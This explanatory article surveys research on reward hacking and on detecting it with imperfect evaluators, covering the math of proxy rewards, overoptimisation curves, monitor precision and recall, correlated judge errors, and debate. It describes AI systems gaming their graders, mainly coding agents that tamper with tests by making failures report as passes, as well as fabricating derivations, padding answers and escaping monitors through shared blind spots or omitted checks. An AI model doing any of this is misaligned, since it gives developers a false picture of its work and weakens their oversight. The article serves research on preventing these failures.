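# Detecting Reward Hacking by AI Models with Imperfect Evaluators

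## What reward hacking is and how AI models came to grade other AI models

Reward hacking is when an AI model earns a high score from whatever grades it without doing what its developers or users wanted. Before chatbots existed, an AI model playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites that case and gives the first formal definition of reward hacking. It also proves that very few imperfect scores are immune to reward hacking when nothing limits how the model may behave.

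Coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands, are a more recent example. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build bug-fixing tasks to train them. They take an old snapshot of a public code repository, the text of a bug report, and a set of tests that fail on the snapshot and pass once the bug is fixed. The agent edits the code, a script runs the tests, and the agent earns the reward if they pass. An agent that cannot find the bug might instead add a small configuration file that makes the testing tool report every failure as a pass. The script then records a success even though the bug is still there. This is one of three test hacks in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). One of the others ends the test process before any check runs, and the other returns an object built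 to count as equal to anything.

In this case, the intended objective is a working program, and the proxy reward, the measurable score that stands in for it, is whether the tests pass. The agent is the overseen model, and an evaluator is anything that judges its work, whether a script, another model or a person. Reward hacking differs from an ordinary grading mistake, such as when tests with poor coverage pass a wrong fix that the agent offered in good faith. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats hacking as a special case of such false positives, in which the agent actively exploits a weakness instead of benefiting from it by accident. Reward hacking also differs from reward-seeking, in which a model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking may still lead to honest work.

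### How a score shapes a model

An agent can learn the reporting trick without being shown it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several complete attempts at a task, a reward function scores each one, and an update to the model makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely next time. Because the attempts are the model's own, it can find a strategy that appears in no human demonstration. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, describes this as the method's main advantage over imitation. The model can find an extra checking step that no demonstrator thought of, but it can also find a way to rewrite the test report.

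The arithmetic of one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, shows how quickly a lucky hack can take hold. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the "advantage" of attempt *i*, with reward $r_i$, as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

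A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the agent tries to fix the same bug eight times. Seven honest attempts fail and score 0, while the eighth rewrites the report and scores 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the hack receives an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest failure about −0.4. The update makes the model more likely to repeat the hack and less likely to repeat the honest attempts, some of which may have been close to a real fix.

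### Where the score comes from

At first, people supplied the scores. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues set the pattern for later work by training a network on human comparisons between short clips of an agent's behaviour, then training the agent to maximise the reward that the network predicted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces how AI companies applied this method, known as RLHF, to language models, with OpenAI's InstructGPT and then ChatGPT as the best-known results. RLHF uses human preferences to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a score. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ converts their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. InstructGPT's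 reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and could then grade any number of new answers without a person, so RLHF already has one model grading another.

The next step was to replace the human raters. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, called a judge, makes the comparisons. Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in its 2022 work on Constitutional AI, where a model picked the better of two answers using a written principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI preference data has less noise than human preference data but more bias. Bias is the more serious problem for reward hacking, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of graded attempts, while a consistent error rewards the same wrong behaviour every time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward signal inherits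 the judge's blind spots.

*Tulu 3* (2024) gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to a method that keeps the RLHF set-up but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the result against a rule. The verifier might compare a number with an answer key or run a set of unit tests. A correct result earns a fixed reward and anything else earns zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made this the standard way to train models that reason at length, and the coding agent with its bug is a typical example. Flattery and confident prose don't affect the verifier's score, but it checks only a narrow part of the model's work, and the reporting trick works by feeding it a false result.

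The use of judges has nonetheless spread, for reasons that Yang and colleagues give. Many useful tasks have no answer key. Reading each response takes more work as reasoning grows longer and tasks take more steps, and when the work approaches expert difficulty, human graders may need a model's help to find the errors. So developers now give judges detailed marking schemes, or rubrics, for tasks that no simple program can check. Some also let the model grade itself. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a system for reasoning about sound, the critic is a copy of the trained model, and training also includes a separate reward for correct final answers.

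### The training objective

Whatever the source of the score, the standard objective, which RLHF made familiar, has the same form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a task drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is the model's entire response. The model being trained, also called the policy, is $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each possible response. The proxy reward is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model has drifted from that copy. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid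 x)$ over the new model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is needed because a model that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives a more specific reason, which is that the model may drift into unnatural or low-quality text that the reward model happens to score highly. The penalty makes sense against strange text, since the reference model would almost never write it.

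The penalty offers less protection against the reporting trick. Suppose the reference model already uses the trick in 1% of its attempts at a hard bug, its honest attempts all fail, and $\beta$ is 0.05. If training raises the trick to 90% of attempts and changes nothing else, the average reward rises by 0.89. The divergence is about 3.8, so the penalty offsets only 0.19 of that gain. The penalty depends on how far the model moves from the reference model, and a model can learn to cheat more often without moving far. Some evidence also suggests that the penalty mostly slows the model's change during training. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it acted like stopping training early and did not improve the quality that the model reached at a given distance from its starting point, though the researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to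 their settings.

### Scoring the work and watching for misconduct

Developers use evaluators to produce the training score and, separately, to watch for misconduct. An evaluator that watches for misconduct is called a monitor. In the example, the test script produces the score, while a monitor would read the agent's commands and flag the new configuration file.

The Qwen Team added a monitor of this kind to the training of a coding model. It searched each run for known patterns, such as looking up the original fix online, and cut the reward where it found one. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed the tests using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without a flag rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These effects are large, but the team used the same monitor for training and for measuring the results, so a shortcut missing from its list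 would have counted as a clean pass. Between rounds of training, the team had a reviewing model search for new patterns, which makes missed shortcuts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The risk of missing a hack is greater when the same kind of model serves as both judge and monitor. Suppose a judge scores the bug fix and accepts the line "all tests passed" without checking it. A monitor built from the same model, reading the same record, may well accept it too. If it does, the hack earns its reward without being flagged, and the agreement between the two evaluators looks like confirmation that the fix is sound.

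Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much this can matter. If two evaluators wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two evaluators that miss 10% and 5% of false claims will both miss 0.5% of them if their errors are uncorrelated. If the better evaluator misses only claims that the other also misses, both miss 5%, ten times as many, although neither has become less accurate. At a correlation of 0.25, about what the team measured between the text answers of different models, both miss roughly 2.1%.

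The evidence for the obvious remedy, using a different company's model as the monitor, is limited. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models using probes, which are small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of probe. Adding more judges also has limited benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families provided about as much independent information as two when judging how pairs of sentences relate logically. More capable models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.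 All four studies used questions or fixed claims, not records of agents at work, so the exact numbers may not carry over to reward hacking. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more when one model judges another's output.

A model can also be too lenient when it reviews its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and then rate them. When models rated patches in a fresh conversation, they scored a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. When they rated a patch in the same turn in which they had written it, that figure fell to 89%, largely because they rated the broken ones more leniently. Many coding tools likewise have one model write a change and then review it.

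### Grading the result or the steps

How much of the run an evaluator grades also affects what it can catch. Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision also scores the intermediate steps. Lambert describes a reward model for each. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is correct, and a process reward model learns from labels on each reasoning step, typically correct, neutral or incorrect. Outcome supervision can't distinguish the agent that rewrote the test report from one that fixed the bug, but an evaluator using process supervision can mark down the edit to the reporting file because it grades that edit as a separate step.

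The Qwen Team's records suggest why the steps matter. In a training environment from which they had already removed several known leaks, 59.99% of all runs passed the tests. Runs in which the agent tampered with the tests passed only 47.29% of the time, so something close to the trick in the example did not help on average there, though agents may tamper mostly when they are stuck, which would by itself lower the figure. Runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72.34% of the time. The final code in such a run may be correct, and only the steps leading to it show that the agent copied it. Process supervision also has drawbacks, because someone or something must judge every step, and those judgements are again a proxy.

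### Measuring how well a monitor works

Three numbers describe a monitor's performance. Recall is the share of hacks that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are hacks. Suppose the coding agent hacks the tests in 1% of 10,000 runs, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
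|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 90 hacks and raises 495 false alarms, so its precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Precision is low mainly because honest runs outnumber hacks by 99 to 1, so even a small false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. If the agent hacked 10% of its runs, about two thirds of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. With hacks at 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for similar precision. False alarms matter in training as well as in review, because penalizing an honest run teaches the model to avoid honest work.

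Monitors that have been tested are often worse than this imaginary one. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell hacks from honest failures. A capable model caught between 6 and 11 of 14 exploits, depending on the prompt and conditions, with at most 3 false alarms in 35 honest runs. Smaller models could catch more only by flagging more honest failures. If 1% of runs were hacks, a monitor that caught 11 in 14 hacks and wrongly flagged 3 in 35 honest runs would be right in fewer than one alarm in ten. Samples this small also leave the error rates uncertain, since even zero false alarms in 35 honest runs would be compatible with a true false positive rate of about 8%.

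Recall is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. A reviewer can estimate precision by checking the alarms, but to estimate recall, they must also find the hacks the monitor missed. If they search with a model that misses the same kinds of hacks as the monitor, their estimate will be too high.

Researchers disagree about how far better evaluators can solve these problems. Some think failure is inherent because every score leaves something out, and a capable model will tend to find the omission during training. Others expect stronger evaluators to keep up if developers keep improving them alongside the models they oversee. Still others doubt that outputs and actions can ever be enough to establish whether a model has reward hacked, so they look for evidence in the model's internal activity or its own reports of what it did.

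## The view that learned evaluators will always leave something to exploit

Researchers who expect evaluators always to fail somewhere think reward hacking follows from training on any incomplete score, even when nobody has made a careless mistake. Their argument doesn't depend on today's judges being weak. Skalse and colleagues supplied the mathematics, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that covers language models, and most of the direct evidence comes from experiments on reward models.

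### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A policy, in this mathematics, is a complete rule for how to behave. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under reward function $R$. Skalse and colleagues call a true reward $R$ and a proxy $\tilde R$ hackable, over some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi') < J_R(\pi)$$

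A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

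That safety disappears once the robot can act randomly. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the two-room proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

The paper's main theorem generalises this. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant or if both rank all policies in the same order. (The abstract gives only the constant case.) Neither exception is much use to a developer, because a constant proxy provides no training signal and a proxy with the same ranking as the true reward has no errors that matter.

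The proof is short if policies can choose at random, before they start, between two ways of behaving. Suppose that a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and that neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both, and some policy is worst on both. Consider random mixtures of these two policies. Any other policy scores the same as some mixture under the proxy, say the one with a 60% chance of the best policy, and the same as some mixture under the true reward. If the mixture under the true reward had a 40% chance of the best policy, the 50% mixture would score lower than this policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward, and the pair would be hackable. So each policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, which means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

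A harder proof extends the theorem to any set of policies that contains all the small variations on at least one of its members. The theorem therefore still applies when we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. The construction starts with the true reward and gradually adjusts it towards a reward function that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Before any pair reverses, some pair must tie. At the first tie, the adjusted reward no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it has not reversed the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result needs one more condition. If each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, the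 points must not all lie on one line. The guarantee still has limited practical use because the construction requires the true reward, which developers lack.

### Why a learned score leaves things out

The theorem takes an imperfect proxy as given. Wang and colleagues try to explain why learned evaluators are imperfect and why training finds the flaws, in what they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They define the proxy gap for a task $x$ and response $y$ as

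$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

where $r^\star$ is what the developers actually want and $\tilde r$ is the score. A negative gap means that the response scores better than it deserves. The true value depends on many qualities at once, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, which they collect in a list $z$. The evaluator is a function $C(z;x,y)$ that reduces the list to a single number. Because $C$ discards information, very different responses can receive the same score: a valid proof and a fabricated one may look alike to a flawed grader.

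The hypothesis attributes reward hacking to three forces. Objective compression is this loss of information, which creates blind spots. Optimisation amplification is training pressure that moves the model into the blind spots, because high scores are often easier to get there. Evaluator–policy co-adaptation occurs when developers repair the evaluator and train the model against it again. Wang and colleagues expect shared blind spots to survive repeated rounds of this, which is the point that supporters of stronger evaluators dispute.

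The survey then sorts hacks into four levels by what they exploit. At the level of surface features, a model learns to pad its answers because long answers look thorough. The survey describes work by Singhal and colleagues in which answers grew longer throughout training and length accounted for a large part of the measured improvement. At the level of reasoning, a model takes the answer from a hint in the prompt and writes out a derivation it never used. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives this response full marks.

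Hacks of the evaluator itself exploit the habits of a particular judge. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system that automatically rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. After one rewrite adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. Finally, a model can interfere with the environment through which the evaluator sees the work. A simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball from human feedback moved between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The coding agent's configuration file, which makes failed tests report as passes, is another hack at this level.

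### How optimisation spreads a rare error

The training objective in the previous section, which rewards a high score and penalizes drift from a reference model, has an exact solution. Multiply the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

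Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows which way training pushes the model. Suppose a model gives sound, padded and fabricated answers, and the evaluator slightly overrates the padded ones and badly overrates the fabricated ones.

| | Proxy score | True value | Share at start | Share at β = 0.05 | Share at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | 0.8 | 90% | 51% | 3% |
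| Padded | 0.90 | 0.5 | 9% | 38% | 41% |
| Fabricated | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1% | 11% | 56% |
| Average proxy score | | | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Average true value | | | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

A fabricated answer scores 0.15 more than a sound one. At β = 0.02, this difference multiplies the odds of a fabricated answer over a sound one by $e^{0.15/0.02}$, or about 1,800. Fabrications rise from one answer in a hundred to more than half, and anyone watching only the proxy score would see steady progress.

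The example assumes part of its conclusion, because a higher score always goes with a lower true value, so quality falls from the start. If the evaluator instead scored each answer 0.1 above its true value, the same reweighting at β = 0.05 would raise the average true value from 0.77 to 0.80. Wahi uses a constant error of this kind to argue that lost information alone doesn't prove that hacking must occur. Hacking depends on whether the errors favour bad answers that the model can produce.

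Wahi also works through a case with five possible outputs, in which the proxy is right about the common ones and overrates two rare, poor ones. Light optimisation raises the average true value from 0.31 to about 0.67. Heavier optimisation then lowers it to 0.40 as the rare outputs become more frequent. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, the average true value falls from the start.

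### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also found a rise followed by a fall. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers needed, so the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels and optimised language models against the proxies. Because they could query the gold model at any time, they could track the "true" reward.

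They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

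with constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods. Under the best-of-*n* formula the peak comes at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The team fitted this formula on data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at *n* = 60,000, so it was a real prediction and not only a description.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so the decline began later and the peak was higher. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

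The fall suggests that the proxy's error was more than well-behaved random noise. If the error were only noise of that kind, optimising against the proxy would improve the model less than the proxy score indicated, but would not make it worse. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the model producing responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

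Later studies have found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preference pairs without training a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality, it found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization can therefore occur without a separate reward model. Penalizing length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

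The 2022 experiments left open how much more optimisation a developer can afford with more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this with a theorem and a larger experiment. In their simplified model, where the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain in true reward satisfies

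$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds however cleverly someone fits the reward model, because the comparisons contain only so much information.

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A $\log M$ curve fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The team selected and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, and did not use human preferences.

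These results support the pessimists by showing that extra data improves safety only slowly. They also imply that a developer can estimate a reasonable stopping point, since Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence budget grow in line with $\log(pM)$. Slower growth would miss possible gains, and faster growth would risk over-optimising against the proxy.

In the 2022 experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimised no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes that finding look less secure. It tested policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against judges that reason before they score. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two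 smallest peaked near the end of the run. With judges that answered without reasoning, larger policies did better at every size tested.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because one measures divergence and the other measures training steps. Still, a more capable model may find the weak points of a reasoning judge sooner, and the 2022 comparison isn't strong evidence against that because it covered only two sizes. The OpenAI researchers warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

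### How far the theorem reaches

Calling a proxy hackable is a much weaker claim than saying it has been hacked. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies wrongly, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either of them. This includes cases where excellent behaviour gets a low proxy score, though they point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future work weight each wrong ranking by the chance of encountering it.

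There is also a technical gap between the theorem and real language models. The theorem requires a set of policies that contains every small variation on at least one of its members. The policies that one network can represent don't meet this condition, because specifying a model's word choices after every possible text would take vastly more numbers than any network has weights.

That gap probably offers little reassurance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches the same impossibility result by looking at small changes to a policy. If some change raises either the proxy or the true reward and lowers the other, the pair is hackable. The same reasoning applies to changes in a network's weights. A proxy is unhackable only if no small adjustment to the weights moves it and the true reward in opposite directions, and a learned evaluator is unlikely to meet that condition. The theorem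 leaves open whether training makes the harmful adjustments.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a rival definition of reward hacking that leaves more room for success. It starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward over the ordinary behaviour of a reference policy. Hacking occurs when optimising this proxy makes the model do worse than the reference policy. The paper proves that optimising the proxy with a suitable penalty for drifting from the reference policy improves the true reward, even though nobody can observe that reward. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes the method as balancing pursuit of the proxy against staying close to the reference behaviour.

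The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of how much more common a behaviour has become. In the example with three kinds of answer, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.53 to 2.8, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 2.2 to 32, mostly because of the fabrications. Penalizing drift in how often the model visits each situation and takes each action gave higher true reward in all the paper's test environments, and the chi-squared version often did better than the Kullback–Leibler version.

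So a hackable proxy can be safe to optimise a little. But the guarantee depends on the proxy being informative initially, so it would not cover the three-answer example, where score and value conflict from the start.

### What the Proxy Compression Hypothesis leaves open

Wang and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call the eventual fall in quality "a structural guarantee". The constant-error case is a counterexample, and Wahi cites research on selection among sampled responses that found several possible patterns, including steady improvement. Distance from the starting model also doesn't determine how far a policy's score exceeds its value. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, and the proxy overrates one of them. A policy that moves slightly towards the overrated output has a larger gap between score and value than one that moves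 more than twenty times as far in another direction.

The hypothesis is most useful for organising findings after the fact. Its categories are loose. The survey lists flattery under surface features, then describes a deeper form that works at the level of reasoning. The hypothesis also gives no way to calculate how often a model will hack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The hypothesis would lead us to expect more hacking under stronger optimisation, but so would many other accounts, and it can't be used to derive either number or explain why measured rates differ widely between developers. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against combining different mechanisms, such as flattering a reward model and tampering with a test environment, into a single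 rate.

A more exact version of the argument goes some way towards answering this. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow a model from the economics of employment, in which workers neglect whatever their employer can't measure. An AI agent divides limited effort among $N$ qualities, and the evaluator covers only $K$ of them. If $w_i$ is the real importance of quality $i$ and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluator's score, the agent behaves as though its importance were

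$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluator covers it}\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the developers' real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never divides its effort in the best way, and that its output is always worth less than it could be. They call the ratio $\tilde w_i/w_i$ a distortion index. A developer could estimate it before deployment by measuring how sensitive a reward model is to each quality and asking experts how much that quality matters. The developer would then expect the agent to overdo qualities with a high index. Wang and Huang say this is why models flatter users and pad answers. They also argue that evaluation coverage shrinks as agents gain tools, because combinations of tools multiply faster than evaluation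 budgets grow.

This brings the hypothesis closer to being testable, but an inevitable loss can still be small. For example, an evaluator might weight one of two equally important qualities correctly and miss the other. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality and 20% into the other. The total value is only about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best. A bigger loss would require an agent that responds more strongly to the score, or a neglected quality that is essential to the task, and both depend on the particular model and task.

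The model describes an agent that neglects part of its work, so it fits hacks like padding better than hacks like rewriting a test report. Its index can help a developer find qualities that a score weights badly. But it can't rank the qualities the evaluator doesn't see at all, because they all have the same index, $1-\lambda$, and it can't reveal one that nobody has thought to list.

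## The view that stronger evaluators can keep up

Researchers who expect evaluators to keep up can accept that nearly every proxy is hackable in the formal sense. An imperfect evaluator may still be good enough, as long as honest work remains the easier way to score well and developers fix weaknesses about as fast as the model finds them. In the overoptimisation experiments of 2022, the policy was optimised against a frozen reward model that scored answers without reasoning about them, but developers can now use much better evaluators.

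### Why checking can be easier than doing

Finding a bug in a large program can take hours of reading and failed attempts, while confirming a fix may take one run of the right test. An evaluator can reject a piece of work after finding one serious flaw, whereas the author has to get every step right. An evaluator also doesn't need to know how to fix a bug to see that rewriting the test report doesn't fix it.

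Developers can also give the evaluator advantages that the model lacks, such as an answer key, hidden tests or the full record of commands. They can let it reason for longer than the model did, or have it judge the same work several times and average the results.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) offers some support for this view. The researchers had a coding agent search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B, an open model much smaller than the frontier ones, find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. For each proof, at least one of the resulting prompts led the model to the real error. The model can therefore find these errors, but the test was generous because the agent tuned the prompts on the same proofs. A developer who didn't already know where the error was would also have to decide which prompt's output to believe.

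Checking an answer isn't always easier than solving the problem, though. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a judge assess whether the final answer to a maths problem was right, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A mistake in the working doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

### How well models find planted errors

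For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions in fields from surgery to programming and had experts identify the errors in the flawed ones. They then asked models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the error was. The table gives the share of errors that the best model named correctly.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
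|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Explanations of surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% |
| Explanations about Lojban, a constructed language | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about a program that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The human figures are rough, since the one for medical exam questions comes from a single clinician. The last row matters most for reward hacking, because a model that copies an answer and invents a derivation produces the kind of text covered there. Experts did even worse on that row, but they often disagreed with each other, so some of those errors may be matters of opinion.

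A judge can also reject a solution without knowing what is wrong with it. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. Judges seem to do better when they can also see a correct solution. On graduate-level science questions, the best model identified the first error 69% of the time when it saw only the flawed solution, while OpenAI's o3 did so 79% of the time when it also saw a correct one. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

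In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested newer models by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Running the same model again found nothing new, but the pooled comments of every system caught 93. This is more encouraging than the earlier finding that nine judges were worth about two, though the pooled figure counts an error as caught if any system caught it and ignores false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were right.

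All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. An agent that leaves a failed check out of its report may be just as hard to catch, unless the evaluator can also see the agent's commands.

### Critique and debate

An evaluator that can't find a flaw may still recognise it when someone points it out. In critique, one model looks for flaws in another model's work. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue opposing sides and a weaker judge decides which side is right. Proponents of both methods hope that a capable model will point out flaws the evaluator would otherwise miss.

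Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind have the best evidence so far that this can reduce reward hacking during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. The trained model played both solver and critic. The solver wrote an answer, the critic argued against it within a word limit, and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, $r$, and the critic's was $1-r$. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

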